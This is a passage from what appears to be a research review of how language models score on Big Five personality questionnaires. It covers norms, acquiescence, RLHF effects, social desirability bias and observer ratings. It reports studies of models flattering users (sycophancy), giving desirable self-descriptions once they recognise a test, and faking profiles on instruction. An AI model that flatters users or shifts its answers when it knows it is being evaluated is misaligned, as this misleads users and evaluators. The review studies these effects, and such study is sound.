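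Some researchers do not use human norms. *SAC* (2025), which scores models on 16 traits, assumes that people average about 3 on a five-point scale. All its models scored at least 4.5 on warmth, intellect, emotional stability and complexity, and 2 or less on distrust, anxiety and emotionality. Even with the human variances the paper assumes, a score of 4.5 is at least 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The paper nevertheless treats the scores as similar to people's and as further proof of human-like behaviour.

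For text-davinci, an assumed average of 3 would change the result completely. The average distance would rise from 0.43 points in text-davinci-002 to 0.94 in text-davinci-003, and RLHF would seem to have more than doubled it.

The midpoint is more useful as a control. A respondent who picked "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" for all 120 items would be 0.51 points from the norms of Kajonius and Johnson, slightly closer than either model. A distance of about half a point is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about human personality.

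### Agreement with everything

Part of the difference between text-davinci's scores and people's may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. When Johnson shortened the IPIP-NEO from 300 items to 120, he chose not to balance regular and reverse-keyed items, because he prioritized high alphas and had seen little convincing evidence that acquiescence matters much when people fill in questionnaires. As a result, only 29% of the agreeableness items are regular, compared with 75% of the extraversion items.

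This design is risky for a language model. The table shows the actual scores of text-davinci-001 next to those a respondent would get by answering "Moderately Accurate" to every item. In the shares, an item counts as regular if agreeing with it raises the trait named in the row.

| Trait | Regular items | "Moderately Accurate" to everything | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 29% | 2.58 | 2.66 |
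| Conscientiousness | 46% | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| Extraversion | 75% | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| Emotional stability | 29% | 2.58 | 2.12 |
| Openness | 50% | 3.00 | 3.23 |

The match is very close on three traits. The researchers attribute the two earlier models' low scores to a preference for neutral answers, but purely neutral answers would score 3 on every trait, so this explanation fits text-davinci-001 less well than text-davinci-002. A tendency to agree would also explain why text-davinci-001 scored 2.66 for agreeableness on this questionnaire and 3.42 on the researchers' other questionnaire, a 100-item set of Big Five markers. The gap was 0.62 points for text-davinci-002 and only 0.19 for text-davinci-003.

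Some of the apparent rise in agreeableness may therefore be due to a fall in acquiescence. Between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreeableness rose by 1.31 points on the 120-item questionnaire and by 0.88 on the 100-item one. The smaller increase is still large, so acquiescence is unlikely to account for the whole rise.

### How reliable were these scores?

Extraversion failed most of the researchers' own reliability checks. Its alpha was −2.64 on the 120-item questionnaire and −0.07 on the 100-item one, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 in people. Extraversion scores from repeated runs of the 120-item version correlated at only 0.29. Scores from that version correlated at 0.38 with those from the 100-item version and at −0.24 with those from the Big Five Inventory. Emotional stability also had a low alpha on the 120-item questionnaire, at 0.53. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had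 alphas between 0.90 and 0.98.

All these figures rest on three models, each run at five temperatures. Text-davinci-003 scored far higher than the other two on agreeableness and conscientiousness, so any two tests that detected this difference would correlate at nearly 1. On extraversion, the three models' averages were within 0.08 points of one another on the 120-item questionnaire, so there was little except noise to correlate. The checks may therefore overstate how well the tests measure agreeableness and understate how well they measure extraversion. The same applies to the researchers' behaviour test, in which the models described what they would do on 35 everyday occasions per trait and a classifier labelled the descriptions. Its results correlated with the 120-item scores at 0.08 for extraversion and between 0.61 and 0.88 for the other traits.

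The researchers attribute the larger gains in agreeableness and conscientiousness to RLHF's emphasis on harmlessness, which they consider closer to these traits than to extraversion or emotional stability. Their 100-item results don't fit this explanation well, because emotional stability rose by 1.22 points between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, more than agreeableness did.

### ChatGPT and FLAN-T5 in *Humanity in AI*

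*Humanity in AI* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a larger set of models with human averages, again on a 120-item IPIP questionnaire. According to its abstract, the most human-like "pre-trained" model is FLAN-T5, with an average distance of 0.34 points, and the most human-like chat model is ChatGPT, with 0.22. This difference is not good evidence that chat training brings models closer to people, because both sides of the comparison are flawed.

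The best "pre-trained" score in the study belongs to FLAN-T5, which isn't a base model. Like Flan-PaLM, it has had SFT but not RLHF.

The ChatGPT figure has a different problem. Its row in the main results table is almost identical to the one for ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model that took the questionnaire in Chinese. Five averages and five standard deviations all match to within 0.01, which is very unlikely for two different models, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The table gives ChatGPT's distance as 0.34, the same as FLAN-T5's. That agrees with the trait scores in its row, but those scores may not be ChatGPT's, so its real distance is unknown. The closest model in the table is GPT-4o, at 0.05.

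The study does contain three base models with usable scores whose chat or instruction-tuned versions it also tested:

| Pair | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| BLOOM 7B / BLOOMZ 7B | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment with human preferences brings models closer to average human scores. In these pairs, only Llama 3 moved noticeably closer. BLOOMZ, like FLAN-T5, had instruction tuning without RLHF, so its scores can't be used to test that conclusion.

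BLOOMZ's average distance from human scores is almost the same as BLOOM's, but the two models differ considerably on individual traits. BLOOM scored 0.99 points below people on agreeableness and 0.95 above them on neuroticism. BLOOMZ nearly closed the first gap and halved the second, but it scored 0.94 points above the human average on openness, where BLOOM had scored 0.31 below.

The study's human standard deviations are all close to 1, about twice those of Kajonius and Johnson, although the averages nearly agree. The most likely reason is that the study's figures describe the spread of answers to single items, which vary more than a person's average over 24 items. Dividing a model's difference from the human average by these standard deviations would make every model look about half as unusual as it is.

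Zhang and colleagues also had the models continue passages from student essays and used a classifier to detect personality traits in the continuations. All three post-trained models came closer to the human averages by this method. But the researchers converted the classifier's labels into scores of 1, 3 and 5 using their own rule, and there is no reason to expect those scores to match people's questionnaire scores. GPT-4o's distance from the human averages rose from 0.05 to 0.53 under the same method.

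### Norm comparisons of newer models

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave three OpenAI chat models the Big Five Inventory 20 times each. They published the averages beside human means and standard deviations, which makes it possible to work out each gap in human standard deviations:

| Trait | Human mean | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
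|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | +0.81 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | +0.70 | +0.78 | +1.56 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | +0.67 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | −1.23 | −1.20 | −1.06 |
| Openness | 3.98 | +0.91 | +1.06 | +1.08 |
| **Average distance** | | **0.86** | **0.79** | **0.93** |

GPT-5, the newest of the three models, is the furthest from the human average, mainly because it would score higher on conscientiousness than about 94% of people. Sakai and colleagues suggest that its more accurate and consistent answers may explain this. All three are chat models, so the figures can't show what RLHF contributed.

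Whether these profiles are human-like depends on the standard. Every gap is well inside the middle 95% of people, and the average distances are close to the 0.8 standard deviations expected of a random person. The models would not stand out much as individuals, but it is unusual that all three differ from the human average in the same direction on four of the five traits. In a random group of three people, at least one would usually be less agreeable or more neurotic than average. A respondent who always chose the midpoint would also have an average distance of only 0.68 standard deviations, which is closer to the human averages than any of the three models.

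This study and that of Zhang and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, which was 0.05 points from the human average in one and 0.59 points in the other. Its neuroticism was 2.88 on the 120-item questionnaire, just above the human average, and 1.98 on the Big Five Inventory, far below it. The two human samples have similar average neuroticism, so the norms explain little of the difference. The studies used different questionnaires and prompts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o. A model's distance from a human norm therefore applies only to the test and prompt used, and figures from two studies can't be placed on a single scale.

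Language may matter as well. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 recent models 11 questionnaires in Russian. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism in the older Eysenck Personality Inventory, whereas chat models usually score low. But these scores are on a scale from 0 (the lowest score) to 100 (the highest). Without Russian speakers' scores on the same test, it is unclear whether the models are more neurotic than people.

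### Why studies disagree about the direction of change

A model's distance from a human norm depends on whether post-training raises or lowers each trait score, and studies disagree about that. The table covers the four studies in which a model's score can be compared with that of an earlier training stage or a base model. "Flat" means a change of 0.05 points or less.

| Study | Comparison | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
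|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RealBehavior* | 002 to 003, 120 items | up | up | flat | down | up |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 pairs, 120 items | up in 2, flat in 1 | up in 3 | up in 3 | up in 1, flat in 1, down in 1 | up in 2, flat in 1 |
| Han and colleagues | 6 pairs pooled, Big Five Inventory | up | unclear | unclear | down | up |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 pairs, TRAIT | up in 4 | up in 3, down in 1 | down in 4 | up in 3, down in 1 | down in 3, up in 1 |

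Agreeableness is the only trait that rises overall in every study, though it didn't change in the Llama 3 pair that Zhang and colleagues tested. Han and colleagues found only weak evidence of a rise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 1.44 for the regression coefficient. Openness rises in the three studies that ask a model to describe itself and falls in TRAIT, which asks the model what to do in everyday situations.

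The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B and its chat version appear in two of the studies. The changes from base to chat model were as follows:

| Trait | 120-item questionnaire (1–5) | TRAIT, first wording (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | +7.5 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.45 | −2.1 |
| Extraversion | +0.83 | −12.2 |
| Neuroticism | −0.05 | +6.8 |
| Openness | +0.29 | −12.0 |

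Conscientiousness, extraversion and openness each moved in opposite directions on the two tests, in what should be the same pair of models. The most obvious difference is the tests themselves. The caution that may lower extraversion on TRAIT could lower openness too, whereas on the other test a chat model can agree that it has a vivid imagination without harming anyone. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

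Differences in prompting could also have affected the gap between base and chat models. Zhang and colleagues found that base models didn't follow the questionnaire's instructions, so they gave those models three worked examples before each item, while the chat models got only an instruction. The examples could have shifted the base models' answers.

Even two self-report questionnaires can measure different things under the same trait name. The openness scale in the IPIP-NEO-120 includes items about voting for liberal candidates and being tough on crime, which a chat model may answer neutrally. Kajonius and Johnson found that people's scores on this political part are only weakly related to their scores on the rest of the openness scale. Training a model to stay out of politics would therefore lower its openness score on this test, but not on one that asks only about art and ideas.

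Models that aren't built for chat can also score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Pellert and colleagues found this profile in all six of the models they tested in English, which were BERT-type models built to analyse text rather than hold conversations. Two of their multilingual models also scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. A chat model's profile could therefore come partly from the wording and language of the test, so its scores need to be compared with those of the matching base model.

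### RLHF in text-davinci and DPO in Tulu 2

Adding RLHF to text-davinci-002 apparently raised agreeableness and conscientiousness by more than a point each, whereas applying DPO to Tulu 2 after SFT left all the TRAIT scores almost unchanged. At least four other differences between the two cases could explain these results, so they don't establish that RLHF shapes personality scores and DPO doesn't.

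The tests measure different kinds of change. According to *RealBehavior*, only text-davinci-003 began to choose the extreme options, "Very Accurate" and "Very Inaccurate". Suppose a model answers every agreeableness item in the agreeable direction but only moderately, for a score of 4. If preference training makes it answer "very" each time, its score rises to 5. TRAIT doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers an option, so the same model would score 100 both before and after training. Preference training might have made Tulu 2 more emphatic without TRAIT showing it.

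The models also had different starting points. Tulu 2's SFT data included many answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had already been through RLHF. A model that imitates those answers can pick up the style RLHF produced, leaving less for DPO to add. If so, some of the change that Lee and colleagues measured after SFT is an indirect effect of human feedback on other models. Text-davinci-002 was an earlier model with less of this material to imitate, and its agreeableness score was low enough to rise a lot.

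The preference data may have differed too. UltraFeedback contained little signal about these traits for DPO to train on. OpenAI hasn't released the rankings behind text-davinci-003, but if its contractors favored careful and considerate answers, those rankings could easily have been more imbalanced.

Finally, the training method could matter. But in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO changed the model's answers and PPO did not, the reverse of the pattern here. Zephyr's neuroticism also rose by 17 points after DPO, which is another reason to doubt that DPO is generally harmless to personality scores. The RLHF evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the company that trained them didn't publish the full details of how it did so.

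## Separating personality from the habit of giving desirable answers

In the tests by Sakai and colleagues, GPT-5 scored well above the human average for agreeableness and well below it for neuroticism. A kind and calm respondent would get these scores, but so would one that always gives the answer that sounds best, a habit psychologists call social desirability bias.

Reverse-keyed items expose acquiescence but not the habit of giving desirable answers. A considerate person agrees with "Sympathize with others' feelings" and disagrees with "Get back at others", and so does an inconsiderate person who wants to look considerate. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the situation or the answer format. This bias shifts average scores, so it mainly affects the first meaning of "human-like", having average scores close to people's.

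### Is training on approval the cause?

RLHF is a plausible cause of this habit because it rewards answers that people like. A model that has learned to sound warm and reliable in conversation might also describe itself that way. Some papers treat this as the explanation. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' traits from their stated preferences. It recognized every high trait but at most 40% of the low ones, and the paper attributes the errors to a desirability bias induced by RLHF. However, the errors alone can't show which stage of training produced them.

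Showing that would require testing base models, which the main experiments on desirable questionnaire answers don't include. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their chat versions in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, but they studied the wording of opinion surveys rather than flattering self-descriptions.

There is better evidence on a related habit, agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much the answers in three sets of human preference data agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right. They conclude that these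 results weaken the simple explanation that people's preferences teach models to flatter.

A weak preference can still have a strong effect after training. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable HH-RLHF answer 59% of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference would score that answer about 0.36 points higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would turn a 50-50 split between two such answers into 97-3. In practice, other differences between the answers would also affect their scores.

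Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages a moral verdict as if it were the model's own, then had the user push back. In most lineages, models already gave way before post-training. The effect of a user's opposing opinion on the chance of a changed verdict differed by a median of 0.11 between the base and final models, rising in some lineages and falling in others. Giving way to a user is different from describing oneself favourably, but the result suggests that a chat model's bias may not come from RLHF.

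### More questions in one prompt

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item IPIP questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. They expected a model to have little idea that a single item came from a personality test, but to recognize the test from a longer batch. These are GPT-4's scores:

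| Trait | Change in human SDs | Change in points | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.42 | +0.96 | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Openness | 1.40 | +0.77 | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Agreeableness | 1.20 | +0.77 | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 1.11 | −0.85 | 2.87 | 2.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.89 | +0.73 | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| **Average size** | **1.20** | **0.82** | | |

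Every trait moved in the desirable direction. For the other models, Salecha and colleagues compared one question per prompt with ten:

| Model | Average shift in points | In human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
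| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The abstract gives figures of 1.20 for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but the first is for 20 questions and the second is for ten. At ten questions each, the two models' figures are nearly equal.

In the table, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, shifted twice as much as Llama 2 70B Chat, which had both. A model can therefore acquire this bias without RLHF, and RLHF doesn't necessarily produce a large one. The study didn't include a base model, so we can't tell from it how much of the bias comes from pretraining.

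Several controls suggest that recognizing the test matters. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, a single question produced about the same shift as a batch of five. The bias stayed at a similar level when they paraphrased the items, so memorized wording is unlikely to explain it. Changing the question order or the temperature made little difference.

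Rewriting the items had more effect. GPT-4 shifted by 1.15 human standard deviations when every item was worded so that agreement raised the trait score, and by 0.54 when every item was reverse-keyed. If the whole shift came from a growing tendency to agree, reversing the items should have reversed its direction, so acquiescence can't be the full explanation. It may not even explain the entire difference between the two versions. The standard questionnaire mixes both kinds of item and should have produced a shift between those two, but its shift was about 1.20. The negated sentences in the reverse-keyed version could have weakened the effect in some other way.

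In these results, GPT-4's distance from the human average depends on how many questions each prompt contains. It is 0.24 points with one question per prompt and 0.58 points with twenty, measured against Kajonius and Johnson's norms, which come from a related IPIP questionnaire. The single-question scores aren't necessarily GPT-4's "true" personality, however. Four of the five are within about a third of a point of the middle of the scale, so GPT-4 may have given more neutral answers to isolated questions.

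In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 300 IPIP items to 56 instruction-tuned models, also putting each item in a fresh prompt. They split each model's answers into a trait score and a lean towards one end of the scale. This lean, which equals half of Sühr and colleagues' agree bias, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

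Desirable answers would show up in the trait part, because they depend on what the statement says. In single-item prompts, then, differences in desirability bias explain little of the variation between chat models. Chat models could still all share the same bias, since a shared shift adds nothing to that variation. Meyer and colleagues note that base models have yet to be tested.

### When models share a human bias but not its size

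Salecha and colleagues call the bias human-like. It runs in the same direction as the human bias, but the study did not test whether it is the same size. No human participants saw one question at a time, so GPT-4's shift of 1.20 standard deviations cannot be compared with a human shift. The standard deviation here only describes how much people differ from one another. Human norms also come from people who could see that they were taking a personality test, so the norms already include whatever bias people have. A model with a stronger version of the same bias would score beyond the human average.

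A shift towards desirable answers can also bring a model closer to people, depending on where it starts. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, with each questionnaire's items shown either one at a time or all together. Seeing the whole questionnaire moved answers significantly in the desirable direction in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. For instance, GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21.

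People average about 3 on that scale, so the shift made GPT-4o mini more like them. Overall, the full questionnaire gave scores closer to published norms in 15 of the 16 cases, one of them only narrowly. O'Malley treats the norms only as a rough guide, because they come from particular populations. The high scores on single items may also partly reflect a habit of choosing middle options, which on an anxiety scale means reporting considerable anxiety. The study adds health questionnaires to the evidence, but all four of its chat models have since been superseded, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems.

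O'Malley also distinguishes two uses of such a model. A simulated patient who plays down their drinking may be good practice for a medical student, provided they play it down by a realistic amount, but the same habit would spoil synthetic survey data.

The bias also affects the second meaning of "human-like", which is whether answers are spread as people's are. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares simulated respondents with participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies. On most items, GPT-4.1-mini's answers clustered more narrowly on the desirable option than people's did. On several items, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead favoured both extremes over the moderate answer that people chose more often. Correcting only the average answer would not make either model's distribution match people's.

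### Implied and explicit pressure to look good

Newer chat models also change their TRAIT answers under pressure, even though the questions are about everyday situations rather than the model itself. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT's Dark Triad questions to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3. One prompt promised that the answers were private. Another described a psychological assessment for a job at a treatment centre, without telling the model how to answer. In the job condition, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy.

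Besides creating pressure to look good, the job description may have suggested a less callous character, because the job involved working with patients. But the models could produce other profiles. When Popa and colleagues told them to appear ruthless for a leadership job, most of their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. The very low Dark Triad scores that Lee and colleagues found after SFT may therefore reflect what a model treats as an appropriate answer rather than a limit on what it can express.

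Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, made the pressure explicit and measured it. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine chat models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play each one. Every persona answered the questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. The effect size for trait $t$ is

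$$\tilde d_{z,t} = g_t\,\frac{\overline{\Delta}_t}{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta_t)}, \qquad \Delta_{i,t} = \hat\theta_{i,t}^{\text{fake-good}} - \hat\theta_{i,t}^{\text{honest}}$$

- $\hat\theta_{i,t}$ is the estimated trait level of persona $i$. It comes from item response theory, which estimates a trait from the pattern of answers while allowing some items to reflect it more strongly than others.
- $\overline{\Delta}_t$ is the average change over the personas, and $\mathrm{SD}(\Delta_t)$ is how much the change varies among them.
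- $g_t$ is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other traits, so a positive result always means a more desirable profile.

The result depends on how uniform the change is as well as how large. If the personas change by 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\tilde d_z$ is 2, but an average change of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 gives 1. Values of $\tilde d_z$ therefore can't be compared with the human standard deviations in Salecha and colleagues' tables.

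With ordinary rating scales, the instruction significantly shifted answers towards desirability in all 45 combinations of model and trait. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable in size to those in a meta-analysis of people told to fake, but the human studies used many different tests and scoring methods.

### Choosing between equally desirable statements

Okada and colleagues then tried to make faking harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of IPIP statements from 1 to 9, and an optimization program paired statements about different traits with nearly equal ratings. For example, it paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Am the life of the party" (6.47) with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45). The largest gap in any of the 30 pairs was 0.18 points. To check the models' ratings, the researchers also had them rate 100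 trait adjectives, and these ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

For each pair of statements, the model rates on a seven-point scale which one describes it better and by how much. Counting the choices would give every respondent the same total across traits, so a high score on one trait would force a low score on another. Item response theory avoids this by modelling each choice as the difference between how well the two statements fit the respondent.

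In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. However, the estimated profiles often matched the personas' intended ones less closely than they did with rating scales. Most correlations were still 0.50 or above, which Okada and colleagues regard as acceptable. The weaker match may be partly due to having less information, since the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of a trait or both describe the undesirable end. If a respondent becomes more agreeable, diligent, outgoing, calm and open by similar amounts, both statements in a pair become more accurate, or less accurate, by about the same amount, and the answers hardly change. This makes the questionnaire harder to fake, but it would also largely fail to detect a real improvement if RLHF made a model's behaviour better on all five traits at once.

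*GYROval* (2026) cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may only replace one response effect with another. The obvious risk is that a model favours an option because of its position. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer options moved a small chat model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on the left, so that a preference for one side would not consistently favour a trait.

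Their test also measures how far a model can shift its answers when told to fake, not how desirable its answers are by default. A model that already gives the most desirable answers under the "honest" instruction has little room to shift, so it would look resistant to faking.

### Question wording in base and chat models

Tjuatja and colleagues tested human-likeness by altering survey questions. People's answers change predictably when a question changes form, so a model that responds as people do should show the same changes. They made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and sampled 50 answers to each question. The next table shows the average changes for Llama 2, apparently in percentage points. Positive numbers are changes in the same direction as people's, and asterisks mark statistical significance.

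| Change to the question | Base 7B | Base 13B | Base 70B | Chat 7B | Chat 13B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer ("Wouldn't you agree…") | 1.9* | −11.9* | 7.3* | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.1* |
| Reverse the options | 24.9* | 45.8* | 5.1* | −9.8* | −9.3* | −0.5 |
| Remove the middle option | 1.1 | −3.5* | 12.2* | 20.1* | 21.3* | 26.5* |
| Add "don't know" | 4.3* | 4.1* | 2.4* | −1.3 | −0.2 | 1.6* |
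| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | −60.4* | −55.1* | −42.2* | −7.1 | −7.3 | 4.0 |

The base models' answers changed significantly in the same direction as people's in 9 of 15 cases, and the chat models' answers did so in 5. Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that models with RLHF are less sensitive to wording that sways people. But the base models' answers also changed significantly in the opposite direction in 5 cases, and the chat models' in 2.

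Some of the base models' human-like results could come from guessing. People who have no opinion split between the middle option and "don't know" when offered both, so the researchers looked for a fall in middle answers. A model that guesses among five options picks the middle one 20% of the time, and a sixth option lowers that to 16.7%, a fall of 3.3 points, which is about what the base models showed. The large negative figures for forbidding have a similar explanation, since a model that always chose "Yes", the first option, would score −100 on that test.

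The researchers also added misspellings, which don't change people's answers. Among the settings where a base model and its chat version both reacted significantly, they report that the chat model reacted more strongly in 23 of 29, with effects 81% larger on average. Their full results table seems to contain only 20 such settings, none involving the 70B pair, and the chat model reacted more strongly in 17. This pattern makes the smaller chat models less human-like in this respect, but a base model whose answers depend little on the question will also react less to misspellings.

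Supervised fine-tuning alone appears to produce much of the change in these models on some questions, so RLHF may not be the cause. The study included Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF. Solar's result for forbidding was +6.8, close to the chat model's +4.0 and far from the base model's −42.2. Its result for removing the middle option was 17.5, between those of the other two models. Solar and the chat model learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

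Later studies followed up the acquiescence result. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) criticizes the "wouldn't you agree" wording as a poor test and uses 37,975 question variations, compared with the original study's 176 questions. In English, models tended to answer "No", the opposite of the human bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no", and that the bias persists in current reasoning models. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of base and chat models on newer systems.

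## Checking self-reports against human observers and actual behaviour

A model that calls itself considerate may treat people considerately, or it may only have learned that "considerate" is the good answer. More questionnaires can't settle which, because they all collect self-reports. Researchers can instead ask people to rate a model's personality from what it writes, or put the model in a situation where a trait should show and record what it does. Observers' ratings test the fourth meaning of "human-like", in which a model's self-report matches the impression it makes on people. Behaviour tests whether the questionnaire scores are valid, which matters for all five meanings.

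People's Big Five self-reports agree only modestly with other people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.36 in a meta-analysis cited in *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model whose self-report matched its observers' ratings perfectly would therefore be less human-like in this respect than one whose self-report partly disagreed with them.

### Ratings from people who read the conversations

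Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had GPT-4o play 100 characters. Each had a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. The prompt described these levels with adjectives such as "timid" and "silent". For each character, 15 more copies of the model, with no assigned personality, played friends, relatives and colleagues. Each copy talked with the character five times about everyday situations.

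The character then rated itself on a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Its 15 partners used the transcripts to rate it on the same items, and the researchers averaged the partners' ratings. 16 people also each read five conversations between a character and one partner and filled in the questionnaire about the character. The table shows how far the models' self-ratings and partner ratings were from the human ratings, and how well they correlated with them.

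| Trait | Distance, self-report | Distance, observer models | Rank correlation, self-report | Rank correlation, observer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.28 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 1.19 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 1.07 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The distances are in points on the five-point scale. A rank correlation compares only how two sets of ratings order the characters, so it isn't affected if one set is higher overall.

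The observer models were closer to the human raters on every trait, and the same was true when Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. Part of this advantage arises because an average of 15 ratings tends to fall near the middle of the scale, where it can't be very far from anyone's rating, while the self-reports were often extreme. Rank correlations, which don't have this problem, were higher for the observers in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and trait. They were slightly higher for GPT-4o's self-reports on conscientiousness and extraversion, and higher for Llama 3's self-report on extraversion (0.78 against 0.60).

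With 16 human ratings, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be distinguishable from zero. The correlations of 0.47 and 0.43 for conscientiousness both fall short of that, so they are effectively tied. It is also unclear whether each model had its own human ratings. If all three were compared with the same 16, the agreement among the models is less impressive than it looks.

The characters' self-reports correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 with the trait levels in the prompt, so they nearly restated the instructions, whereas the human raters and the observer models saw only the conversations. GPT-4o described the assigned personality much more accurately than it acted it out.

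The largest mismatch was on agreeableness, where the observers' ratings averaged 0.91 points (1.07 standard deviations) higher than the self-reports. When people rate themselves and are rated by those close to them, the corresponding gap is no more than 0.27 on any trait. In one example, the prompt gave a character called Ethan the lowest possible agreeableness. His self-report score was 1.7, but the observers gave him 3.0. When his mentor asked for advice on sharing out a project's resources, Ethan suggested distributing them evenly and apologized for not being more help.

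Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training causes this gap by making models act agreeably even when the prompt asks for something else. They didn't test base models, so this is still a guess, and a second study of GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt it.

### Ratings from people who used the chatbot

Zou and colleagues built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o and recruited 500 people to use one each. Each chatbot did one of five tasks: interviewing for a job, helping with problems in public service, offering emotional support, planning travel or teaching. Each prompt used five adjectives to make the chatbot extremely high or low on one Big Five trait, and left the other four alone. After the conversation, the user rated the chatbot on a 15-item version of the Big Five Inventory. The chatbot also rated itself.

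The next table averages the published scores over the five jobs, so each figure covers 50 chatbots.

| Trait in the prompt | Self-report, high | Self-report, low | Users, high | Users, low | Difference, self-report | Difference, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.86 | 1.22 | 4.00 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| Agreeableness | 4.87 | 1.50 | 4.11 | 1.69 | 3.37 | 2.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.82 | 1.14 | 4.15 | 3.54 | 3.68 | 0.60 |
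| Neuroticism | 4.87 | 1.06 | 2.76 | 1.79 | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| Openness | 4.88 | 1.33 | 3.75 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 0.48 |

In the self-reports, chatbots high in a trait and chatbots low in it scored at opposite ends of the scale, and this held for every trait. Users saw a large difference only in agreeableness. They rated the chatbots with extremely low conscientiousness at 3.54 for conscientiousness, above the middle of the scale, and the extremely neurotic ones at 2.76 for neuroticism, below the middle.

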